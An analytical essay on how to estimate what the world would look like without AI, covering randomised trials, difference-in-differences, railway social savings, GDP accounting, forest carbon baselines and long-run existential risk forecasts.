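Soares calls his numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and says they come from no quantitative model. He gives them because they are more informative than words like "likely". They cannot establish how good a world without superintelligence would be, and the difference between 18% and 82% is useful mainly as a warning to specify the comparison world carefully. Comparing averages instead of medians could also give a different verdict, but calculating an average would require a numerical value for each class, and Soares provides none.

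## Estimating the missing world over years and decades

After specifying a comparison world, an evaluator still has to work out how it would have gone. Let Y(1) be an outcome with AI and Y(0) the outcome without it. The effect of AI is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody ever observes both, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. If a programmer fixes a bug in 50 minutes with an AI tool, she cannot then time herself fixing it without the tool, because she already knows the answer. Similarly, nobody can observe a country's 2025 both with and without AI.

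Every method of estimating Y(0) replaces it with something that people can observe or calculate.

| Method | What replaces the world without AI | Key assumption | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People or tasks that chance assigned to go without AI | The groups differ only by chance, and people keep to the rules | People refuse to work without AI |
| Comparison group | Places or firms that did not adopt AI | Without AI, both groups would have changed alike | AI affects the comparison group too |
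| Economic model | A calculated economy with AI removed | The model describes how people would have adapted | Indirect effects go missing |
| Stated valuation | The payment people would accept to give AI up | People know what AI is worth to them | One person giving up AI differs from everybody doing so |
| Developer's own estimate | A company's judgement of its progress without AI | The company can judge this accurately and has no reason to shade it | The company has a stake in the answer |

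### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which people may use AI, or which tasks they may use it for. They can't observe what the same person would have done under the other condition, but large, randomly chosen groups are alike on average, so the group without AI shows roughly what the other group would have done without it. The researchers must be able to withhold AI and to measure the outcome in the same way for both groups.

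Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

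The researchers measured the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

After adjustment for task difficulty, S was +19%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and even after finishing, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

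The programmers were good at judging which tasks would take longer, but wrong about the direction of AI's effect. People who have used a tool for months may therefore still misjudge how they would have managed without it. The finding about speed is much narrower, because it concerns early-2025 tools and participants who knew their large, mature projects so well that AI could help them less. The estimated slowdown was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

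Keeping AI away from a control group takes effort. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 76 of 153 laboratory novices to work for eight weeks with the internet but without language models. They blocked the models on the study's laptops and network, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody outside could help. Four of the 76 still reported using AI tools occasionally. Excluding those four did not change the study's conclusions, but more AI use in the control group would have made the two groups more alike and hidden part of any effect.

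By late 2025, many programmers no longer wanted to be in a control group. In a follow-up trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, a growing share of those invited refused to do half their work without AI (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

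In an invented example, eight tasks take 10 hours each with or without AI, and two take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without. Together, the ten tasks take 84 hours with AI and 120 without, a saving of 30%. If the programmer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up, the trial finds no saving.

In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

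Researchers could pay more, run shorter trials or set the tasks themselves. They could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would deter even more of the people who rely on AI most.

Even if every participant followed the rules, a trial would not show what a world without AI would be like, because it takes AI away from a few people for a short time while everyone else keeps it. Becker and colleagues, for example, let the programmers in their control group use search engines, some of which run partly on AI. Such a trial measures the effect of having access to AI in a world that already contains it. A no-AI baseline also removes AI from the programmers' colleagues, customers and competitors.

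### Comparison groups

When researchers cannot assign AI at random, they can compare places that adopted it with places that did not. A simple comparison misleads if the adopters were already richer or growing faster. Difference-in-differences accounts for fixed gaps between places by comparing changes instead of levels, which requires measuring both groups before and after adoption.

Suppose region A adopts AI after year 2, while regions B and C do not. The numbers are an invented index of living standards.

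| Region | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adopts AI after year 2) | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| B | 40 | 42 | 44 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 72 |
| Half B, half C | 50 | 54 | 58 |

Between years 2 and 3, A gains 8 points, B gains 2 and C gains 6. Comparing A with B gives an estimated AI effect of 8 − 2 = 6 points, while comparing A with C gives only 2. Difference-in-differences assumes that, without AI, A would have changed by the same amount as the comparison region. That assumption is doubtful for both regions, because between years 1 and 2 A gained 4 points, while B gained 2 and C gained 6.

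Synthetic control builds a better match for A by taking a weighted average of several places that had not adopted AI. The researcher chooses weights that reproduce A's history before it adopted AI. Half of B plus half of C gives 50 and then 54, the same as A. This mixture reaches 58 in year 3, so the estimated effect is 62 − 58 = 4. In practice the method needs a longer history, since a mixture can match two points by luck. It also assumes that A would have kept matching the mixture if it had not adopted AI. If A had also discovered oil in year 3, the estimated effect of AI would wrongly include the effect of the oil.

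### When no untouched group is left

Both methods also require that AI has not affected the comparison regions. Suppose C's businesses copied AI-designed products from A, and this accounted for 4 of C's 6 points of growth in year 3. Without AI, C would have reached 68 and the mixture 56. The true effect on A would therefore be 6, and the spillover hides a third of it.

A spillover can also exaggerate the estimated effect. If A's firms use AI to take customers from firms in B and C, the comparison regions do worse than they would have without AI. The researcher then counts all of A's gain as progress, although part of it is a transfer from B and C, and counts the harm to B and C as a further benefit of AI.

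As AI spreads, the error can hide its entire effect. If AI raises the index by 10 points in every region, the regions still move together and the estimated effect is zero. Later adopters can serve as a comparison group only until they adopt. Even a region that bans AI is affected by it through trade, research and foreign armies that use it. That region's outcomes show how it fares without AI in a world that has it, which could be much better or worse than how it would fare if nobody had AI.

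Comparison groups are most useful for limited changes early on, such as when some schools adopt an AI tutoring system and others do not. Once AI is in use everywhere, no group without it remains for comparison.

### The US economy without railways

Where no comparison group exists, researchers can model the missing world. In the best-known example, *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economist Robert Fogel asked how large the American economy of 1890 would have been if nobody had invented railways, which historians had considered indispensable. In a review of the book, Lance Davis writes that historians had long used counterfactual arguments, sometimes without noticing, but that stating one explicitly was still foreign to most of them.

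Fogel measured the "social savings" of railways, the extra cost of doing the same work without them. If moving 1,000 tonnes of grain costs $5 a tonne by rail and $8 by canal, the saving is $3,000. The method requires the quantities shipped and the cost by each route.

For trade between regions, Fogel took wheat, corn, beef and pork, and sampled 30 of the 825 possible routes between western and eastern cities. He estimated how shippers would have minimised their costs with and without railways. To the price of water transport he added the cost of lost cargoes, slower journeys and canals that froze in winter. The social savings came to 0.6% of national output. (Davis points out that Fogel never solved the mathematical problem he had set up for choosing routes, and instead used what he assumed the solution would be.)

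Shipping within regions mattered more, because without railways some farmland would have been too far from water to be worth farming. Fogel estimated this loss at 2.1% of output, or 1.0% to 1.2% if people had built more canals and better roads instead. He concluded that without railways the United States would have reached the income per person of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of that year. In the terms used for AI, never having railways would have set the country back by 1890 about as much as a three-month delay.

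The method's main assumption is that people would have kept shipping the same goods between the same places. They would actually have adapted, for instance by growing crops elsewhere, so the method overstates the loss. Davis regards the overstatement as a strength, since Fogel chose assumptions that worked against his own claim that the loss was small.

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck reassessed Fogel's estimate in 2016 by calculating how much value agricultural land would have lost as counties lost access to markets. They found a loss of 3.2% of output, close to Fogel's 2.7% before allowing for extra canals and roads. Both estimates relied on another assumption that worked in Fogel's favour, that businesses were already using labour and materials efficiently, so a small increase in production would be worth no more than it cost.

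Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, dropped that assumption after examining census records of American manufacturing. Factories spent only about 80% of their revenue on average, which suggests that many produced less than was worthwhile. Suppose a factory could turn an extra $100 of labour and materials into goods worth $120. If a railway brings new customers and the factory spends $1,000 more to supply them, society gains $200 that a calculation of transport costs leaves out.

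Hornbeck and Rotemberg first compared counties and found that productivity grew more where access to markets improved more between 1860 and 1880. But this comparison could not measure the national effect, because some counties had grown by drawing workers and materials away from others, and because railways had increased the total amount of labour and materials in use. They needed a model of the whole economy to account for both.

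| Assumption about 1890 without railways | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| People ship the same goods by other means | 2.7% |
| Production moves between counties, and the total population stays the same | 5.5%, plus the 2.7% in transport costs |
| The population is smaller, and workers are as well off as they actually were | 27% |

The last row differs so much because many immigrants would not have come. Even with the economic effects estimated, the size of the loss still depends on the choice of value function. Workers in that smaller country are no worse off than the actual workers were, so someone who cares about average wellbeing may see little loss. Someone who adds up the value of every life also has to ask where the missing people would have lived, and how well.

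A social-savings estimate for AI would have the same weaknesses. Suppose a company's AI answers a million customers at $1 each, and human staff would cost $5 each. The estimated saving would be $4 million, but without AI the company might have answered fewer questions, or designed a product that prompted fewer. People also take on different work when they have AI, as some programmers told METR. Pricing the same list of tasks with and without the technology makes less sense as the change gets larger.

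### US growth without AI investment

Estimates for a single recent year can disagree just as sharply. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* that the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information-processing technology. AI therefore seemed to account for nearly all the growth. According to Gizmodo, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis later attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment.

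Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put the contribution for the year at "basically zero". Futurism quotes him as saying this is because the United States imports most of its AI equipment. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. If companies spend $100 billion on data centres and $70 billion of that goes on foreign chips, investment rises by $100 billion but GDP rises by only $30 billion. In this example, estimating GDP without AI by removing the investment but not the imports would make AI's contribution look more than three times its actual size.

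Economists at Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase also put the direct contribution as low as zero, according to ColoradoBiz. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman's economists had earlier estimated about 0.1 percentage points of annualised growth by adding up equipment, buildings, intellectual property and net exports. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes the estimate of zero. It puts the contribution to growth in 2025 at 0.4 points as officially measured, and at 0.6 points after correcting for a shortcoming in the official statistics.

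Correcting for imports doesn't always bring AI's estimated contribution to GDP growth close to zero. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimated that, after this correction, AI spending added about 0.73 points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts alone had subtracted 0.45 points.

These calculations show how much of the measured growth consisted of AI investment. Estimating how the economy would have grown without that investment is harder, because the builders, electricity and borrowed money would have had other uses. If the data centres in the example add $30 billion to GDP, but $20 billion of other production would have taken their place, the true effect is $10 billion. AI could also have had a larger effect than the accounts show, for example if rising share prices encouraged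 people to spend more. The 2025 dispute concerns only the accounting, but its answers still ranged from almost all of the growth to none of it.

### What people would accept to give AI up

GDP poorly measures the value of a service that costs its users little or nothing. Economists can instead ask people how much they would have to be paid to go without it. In careful studies, researchers offer each participant a sum to give up the service for a month. They then pay some of those who accept, which gives participants a reason to answer honestly, and check that the people they pay don't use the service.

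If 1,000 users of an AI assistant would each need at least $40 to give it up for a month, the assistant is worth at least $40,000 a month to them. This includes benefits other than saved time. Some programmers in METR's first trial said working with AI took less effort, so they might reasonably have paid for it even though it slowed them down.

The method assumes that people know what they would lose. Programmers who thought AI was cutting their time by 20% when it was adding 19% would have asked for too much money to give it up, if speed was what they cared about. Programmers who refused to join METR's second trial also put a value on AI, in a sense, since they preferred keeping it to earning $50 an hour. But their refusals don't establish a price for AI, because some of them might have accepted the earlier rate of $150.

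A more serious problem for the no-AI baseline is that the researcher asks each person to give up AI alone. An office worker might demand $500 a month because her colleagues would keep their AI tools and outperform her. If they all lost the tools together, she might accept $50, or even pay for the change. Adding up the individual answers would give a large value for a technology whose main effect was to make people compete to keep up with each other. The total can also be too low, because a person who never uses AI might ask for nothing to give it up, while benefiting from a medicine that AI helped to discover.

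Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the railway companies captured only 7% of the social return on the capital invested, which shows how far private payments can fall short of total value. Surveys can show what a product is worth to its present users, but they leave out everyone who cannot answer, including people not yet born. It would therefore be odd to treat the survey total as the difference in value between our history and one without the product.

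### Developers' estimates of their own acceleration

AI companies make counterfactual claims when they say how much AI speeds up their research. Amodei, for example, has said that AI progress has become faster mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. A company can observe how fast its research is moving, but the effect of AI is the ratio between that speed and the speed it would have reached over the same period without AI tools.

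Companies that adopt AI usually change several other things at the same time, so comparing one year with the next can overstate AI's effect. Suppose a laboratory starts using AI, buys more computing power and hires more researchers, and its progress doubles from 10 units a year to 20. If the extra computing power and researchers alone would have raised it to 16, AI has made the research 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25 times as fast, not twice as fast.

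Measurements of single tasks can also overstate AI's effect. If AI makes programming twice as fast and programming takes up half of a project's time, the project still takes 75% as long as before, so it is only 1.33 times as fast. If the other half is spent waiting for experiments to finish, faster programming cannot shorten it. The share of code that AI writes is even less informative, because without AI people might have written a shorter program or none at all.

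A company could ask its researchers how long their work would have taken without AI, but METR's first trial showed how unreliable such answers can be. It could also withhold AI from randomly chosen projects, though this would slow some of its research. Outsiders lack the records to run either check easily. A company may also have a reason to overstate the acceleration to impress investors, or to understate it to avoid safety rules that become stricter above some level.

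### Inflated baselines in forest carbon projects

Forest conservation offers unusually good evidence about what happens when people profit from the baselines they estimate. Under a scheme called REDD+, projects in tropical countries sell carbon credits for preventing deforestation. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the number of credits depends on how much forest the people running a project say would have disappeared without it.

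If a project predicts that 1,000 hectares will disappear without it and 200 disappear, it claims to have saved 800. If only 300 would have disappeared without the project, it saved 100 and sells eight times as many credits as it should. Nobody can observe the 300, because the world without the project never happened.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, built synthetic controls for forest carbon-offset projects in six countries. They combined unprotected areas with similar pressures and a similar history of forest loss, then tracked forest loss there after each project began. Only 6 of the 26 sites in their final sample showed some evidence of reducing deforestation, generally by less than they had claimed. Eighteen projects had published enough data to check their credits. According to the University of Cambridge,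 only 5.4 million of a potential 89 million credits, or 6%, corresponded to real reductions.

Verra, which certifies these projects, objects in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) that, among other things, the study covered only a minority of the 93 projects on its register. A larger review has since softened one conclusion of West and colleagues and supported the other. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects and found that 36 had reduced deforestation, although for many the reduction was too small to rule out chance. But the 44 projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much as the evaluations supported. Without the nine that issued the most credits, the ratio was about 4.

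Much of the excess came from the areas that projects chose for comparison. One project in Peru used land just outside its border. People could reach that land in 14 hours on average, compared with 26 for the project's own forest, and it already had less tree cover. Loggers and farmers were therefore more likely to clear it, whatever the project did. The rest came from the models that projects used to predict future losses, though Swinfield and colleagues are cautious about how much of the excess to attribute to each source.

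A baseline can be inflated without dishonesty. West and colleagues list strategic inflation as one possible cause, along with poor foresight and rules that fixed a baseline for ten years while conditions changed. Swinfield and colleagues add more direct evidence that incentives played a part. Projects could choose among several approved methods, and earlier research had found that they tended to choose those that gave higher estimates. For some projects, another approved method would have given an estimate close to the independent one. The bias was common but not universal, since three projects had claimed too little.

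People who judge AI have similar incentives. An AI developer gains if others expect the world without AI to go badly, because almost any AI future then passes the counterfactual test, while campaigners against AI gain if others expect that world to go well. The forest projects were off by a factor of ten on a quantity that satellites can measure in neighbouring land, and estimates of a world without AI leave far more room for judgement.

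### Safeguards

One safeguard is to register the baseline before anyone knows how the actual future will turn out, so that a developer cannot lower its estimate of the no-AI world after its own products disappoint. But setting baselines in advance was part of the reason the forest projects received too much credit. Deforestation in Brazil fell sharply after 2004 because of government policy, so forecasts based on earlier rates credited projects with reductions that the policy had caused.

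Registering a rule for estimating the baseline is safer than registering a number. Before a project begins, its owners could commit to a method for choosing comparison areas, and an evaluator could later apply it to what happened there. Swinfield and colleagues recommend issuing credits only after such a comparison. For AI, people could register which regions they will compare, which outcomes they will measure and how they will handle a war or a financial crisis. They would also have to specify what to do once AI reaches the comparison regions, since West and colleagues warn that a long forest project may outlast its suitable control sites.

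Another safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the answer make the estimate. Newer forest schemes use independent data providers and no longer let projects choose their own reference areas. This removes a motive for error, but the estimates can still be wrong. In areas without projects, actual deforestation has differed from advance predictions by as much as 100%. Evaluators who are independent of the projects also may not be independent of one another. West and Guizar-Coutiño, who led several of the six evaluations, also co-wrote the review that combined them. For AI, independent estimators would need access to company records and funding that came from neither the companies nor their opponents.

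West and colleagues ran placebo tests, applying their method to areas with no conservation project to see whether it found effects where none existed. If the method often shows large "savings" in such areas, a similar figure for a real project is weak evidence that the project worked. In a validation test, they also checked whether each synthetic control tracked the project area in the years just before the project started. They discarded one site because the match was poor, and four others because deforestation in the surrounding land had followed a different course.

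A placebo test cannot rule out a hidden cause that affects only the places with projects. Some in the carbon industry argued that projects had deliberately chosen forests under threats that outside researchers could not see. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by calculating how strong such a hidden threat would have to be (*Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, 2026). They compared it with accessibility, the strongest influence they could measure. In 5 of 23 projects, the independent estimate already matched or exceeded the project's claim. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would have explained the gap in 5 more, and one three times as strong would still have left 6 unexplained.

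Anyone who claims to know what the world would have been like without AI could be tested in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster uses a model to estimate that AI raised an index of living standards by 5 points over ten years. The forecaster could run the same model on earlier decades, before capable AI existed, using only information available at the start of each decade. If those forecasts missed by 8 points on average, the 5-point effect could easily be an ordinary forecasting error. The test is weaker for longer periods, because usable records cover many separate decades but few separate centuries.

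## Estimating humanity's long-run course without advanced AI

Methods that can estimate what would have happened without AI over a decade or two are little help over centuries. No comparison group will stay free of AI for that long, and small errors in an economic model compound. Two forecasts of incomes without AI, one assuming 1% annual growth and the other 2%, differ by about a third after 30 years but by a factor of 19 after 300. Forecasters also cannot learn from their errors, because they will not live to see the outcome of a 300-year forecast.

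An evaluator who needs a long-run baseline has to rely on component models, expert forecasts and scenarios. A component model splits the future into parts, such as survival and growth, estimates each one, and combines the estimates with explicit arithmetic. Experts supply numbers where data are missing. Scenarios describe how one event might lead to another, which helps people notice links between the parts. For example, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes a war between great powers in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. Forecasting tournaments can track events that might lead to such a war, but debates about the longer term tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh competing claims.

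### Survival

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 6. This includes extinction and any collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord thinks disasters that kill billions of people without ending humanity's prospects are far more likely.

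*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists the chance Ord gave of an existential catastrophe from each source. He put it at 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with human values, 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 for a group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology. His estimate was 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage.

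In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast such risks and try to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular dangers. Others were "superforecasters", generalists who had predicted events up to about two years ahead unusually well. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

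| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Median superforecaster: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |

Ord's totals should be higher, because he counts more outcomes over a longer period. But he also considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters considered nuclear war about 7 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. The different definitions don't easily explain this disagreement, since a nuclear war seems more likely to cause a lasting collapse, which only Ord counts, than to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors.

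Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters persuaded the other group much during months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The experts may also have been unusual, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

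Later evidence gives little reason to prefer either group. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that could be scored by mid-2025.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk reviewing his own estimates, Ord says that climate risk has fallen and nuclear risk has risen, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. None of these changes was large enough for him to offer new numbers. He says climate risk has fallen because people have cut emissions below the path they would otherwise have taken, and because scientists have narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. A baseline that diverges from actual history before the cuts might not include them,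 but the scientific finding applies to every baseline.

### From one century to ten

Removing AI from Ord's total takes one line of arithmetic if the risks are independent. Humanity then gets through the century only if it avoids both an AI catastrophe and every other kind. Let x be the risk from everything except AI:

(1 − 1/10) × (1 − x) = 1 − 1/6, so x = 1 − 0.833/0.9 ≈ 7.4%

If the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 7.4% per century, the chance of avoiding one for ten centuries is (1 − 0.074)^10, or about 46%. Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers.

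| Assumption | Non-AI risk in the first century | Chance of lasting ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks, constant rate | 7.4% | 46% |
| Ord's separate non-AI figures, combined | 8.7% | 40% |
| AI and other catastrophes never coincide | 6.7% | 50% |
| AI destroys only worlds that something else would have destroyed | 16.7% | 16% |
| A third of the 7.4% risk | 2.5% | 78% |
| Three times the 7.4% risk | 22% | 8% |
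| Risk halves every century | 7.4% | 86% |
| Rate is always 1% or always 13.8%, with equal probability | 7.4% on average | 57% |

The first two rows differ only because Ord rounded his figures. The rows for a third and three times the risk reflect his statement that each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly narrow. *Critical Review of The Precipice* quotes Ord's warning that the total is very sensitive to the few largest risks, which are among the least understood. Without AI, one of the two largest is the risk from unforeseen dangers, which Ord puts at 1 in 30.

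Independence is doubtful because AI affects the other dangers. Ord expects language models to increase the risk of bioterrorism by helping more people make pathogens, unless developers remove that ability. Part of his pandemic estimate may therefore be risk caused by AI, in which case 7.4% is too high for a world without it. But AI could also protect people from other dangers. If a well-behaved superintelligence would arrive after 50 years and end all other risks, the 7.4% would cover only half a century of exposure. Without AI, the exposure would continue at the same rate, and the risk over a full century would be 1 − 0.926² ≈ 14%.

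A constant rate of existential risk is just as doubtful. Ord hopes humanity will reach "existential security", a state in which new norms, treaties and institutions keep the risk low. Bostrom expects the risk from powerful technologies other than AI to grow.

Even if the rate never changes, uncertainty about it matters more as the period gets longer. At a known rate of 7.4% per century, humanity would have about a 0.05% chance of lasting 100 centuries. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 13.8%, the chance is about 18%, almost entirely because the low rate might be correct. An evaluator who asks experts only for their average estimate would miss this effect.

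The same subtraction gives the superforecasters a non-AI extinction risk of about 0.6% by 2100, or 0.8% a century. At that rate, humanity would have a 92% chance of lasting ten centuries. The comparison is rough, because subtracting one group median from another doesn't necessarily give the group's median estimate of non-AI risk.

### Growth and technology

Survival does not guarantee continued progress. *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), by the economist Charles Jones, examines what happens if the world's population keeps shrinking, as it eventually would if fertility everywhere stayed below the level needed to replace each generation. In his model, income per person grows because people discover new ideas, and a smaller population discovers fewer of them.

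In a simple version, researchers are a fixed share of the population and each discovery makes the next one harder. Let g be the current growth rate of income per person, η the rate at which the population shrinks, and β a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Income per person then approaches a ceiling:

final income ÷ present income = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

If g is 2%, η is 1% and β is 3, the ceiling is 7^(1/3), or about 1.9 times present income. A population that shrinks by 1% a year will only ever do as much research as today's population could do in 100 years. With a constant population, growth would slow but incomes would never stop rising.

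A larger share of people could become researchers, especially in countries where many talented people never get the chance. This would raise the ceiling but not remove it. In the example above, tripling the share raises the ceiling from 1.9 to about 2.7 times present income.

A stronger reply is that fertility may recover. At a steady decline of 1% a year, a population of 8 billion would take 300 years to fall to about 400 million. Over that many generations, communities that have large families and pass the habit on would make up a growing share of the population. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how population growth might then eventually push incomes down to subsistence, if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. A great many people would be poor. Incomes also stop rising in Jones's account, but the few people who remain are comfortable.

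Technology could also restore growth. Assadi points out that growth rates changed radically when industry replaced farming, so another acceleration is possible. Without advanced AI, it would have to come from something else, such as genetic enhancement or the specialised AI that some baselines allow. Jones's model shows what follows if the population falls, but not whether it will fall for centuries.

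### Health and political freedom

Long-run estimates of health are mostly assumptions. In his simplest model, Bostrom assumes that life expectancy would not improve without advanced AI. Ord suggests in his review that this is too pessimistic. Experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Ord also expects gains from cleaner indoor air and from sequencing all the genetic material in a sample to detect unknown pathogens. These methods don't depend on superintelligence, but nobody knows how much they would lengthen lives over centuries.

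In his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan gave a rare long-run estimate for political freedom: a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if it fell to one. These are guesses, but they show that his estimate depends most on how many independent countries remain. They exclude regional and shorter dictatorships, which could still make life much worse for billions of people.

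Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global regime would face no outside competition and its leaders would see no evidence of a better way to live. It could therefore survive stagnation, and stagnation might make it more stable. The danger could grow if medicine stopped ageing, because a dictator could then stay in power indefinitely.

### Whether people would choose their future

A rich and healthy civilisation might still develop in a direction that almost nobody wanted. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, one shaped more by competition than by choice. His main historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Farming spread across most of the world even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. No one could choose between the two ways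 of life for humanity as a whole.

Even without advanced AI, space settlers who used all their resources to reproduce and claim more territory could gradually outnumber those who spent some on art, friendship or comfort. After enough generations, people's main remaining desire might be to spread.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that help competitors win but that few people want.
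- Strong coordination between separate powers could have the same effect. Countries cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to rotate their fishing spots and policed the arrangement themselves.
- A strong defensive advantage would let communities ignore their rivals. Before ocean-going ships, farmers could not reach the hunter-gatherers on some remote islands, so these people kept their way of life.

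If an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of these, its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each of the three safeguards a 30% chance when the earlier ones are missing must accept a probability of at least 0.7³, or about 34%. To bring this lower bound below 1%, they would have to give each safeguard about a 79% chance. These figures assume that humanity survives. If its chance of survival is only 46%, the 34% falls to about 16%.

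The bound depends on the claim that people cannot choose their future without one of the three safeguards. Some history counts against that claim, since constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries although they don't seem to be the most competitive ones possible. Assadi replies that rapid technological change may have protected them, because a competitor's advantage at one level of technology may be useless at the next. If technology stagnated, as it does in Jones's model, the slow growth would not only limit incomes but also give competition time to eliminate less competitive ways of life.

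Removing AI has mixed effects on this argument. It rules out another of Assadi's examples, in which digital minds copy and modify themselves to work better until their goals, and perhaps their consciousness, have changed beyond recognition. But it also removes one of the best ways to stop such drift, since AI systems that don't age or die might preserve the goals that people chose for them.

An evolutionary future need not be bad. Competition produced much of what is good in the present world, and Assadi leaves open whether such a future would be good. He also warns that creating a world government to prevent one would increase the risk of global tyranny. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a pleasant civilisation can fall far short of the best, and their argument would still apply if people did choose their future.

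### The direction of values

People's choices would depend on what they come to value. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* lists reasons for optimism. Most people would like others to live well if this requires little sacrifice, and technology keeps reducing the sacrifice needed. Benevolent values have become more common as life has improved, and benevolent people may outcompete aggressive rivals because they trust one another more easily.

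The same essay gives reasons for pessimism. Concern for people of other nations and races is recent, and concern for animals is still patchy. Many people want status or power over others, which not everyone can have. Advertisers and politicians are getting better at leading people away from what they really value.

A central disagreement is whether reflection would correct bad values. One commenter on the essay argues that most bad values come from mistakes about facts or moral reasoning, which people can eventually correct. Another worries that people may not want to improve their values, or may think that purer religious faith would be an improvement. The essay gives no probabilities. Soares gives rough odds, in which humans who keep control usually do well, but does not base them on a model. The evidence for moral progress comes largely from a few centuries of growing wealth, so it is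 weakest for a world in which growth has stopped.

### How to ask for a forecast

Experts can give useful answers about a no-AI world only if they all imagine the same one, so the question should describe it fully. The question should also make clear that the absence of AI is an imposed condition, not evidence of a dictatorship or a collapse.

Forecasters should give a range with probabilities. They could state their 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile for the risk per century. Their answers may also depend on the format. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, their answers were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. Experts may be less susceptible, but interviewers can easily ask for both formats and have people reconcile the difference.

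Connected parts of the future should be estimated together. In an invented example, a world government is 50% likely. With one, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 20% chance of staying free. Without one, it has a 55% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of staying free.

| | Survives | Free, if it survives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | 95% | 20% | 19% |
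| No world government | 55% | 90% | 49.5% |
| Average | 75% | 55% | 34% |

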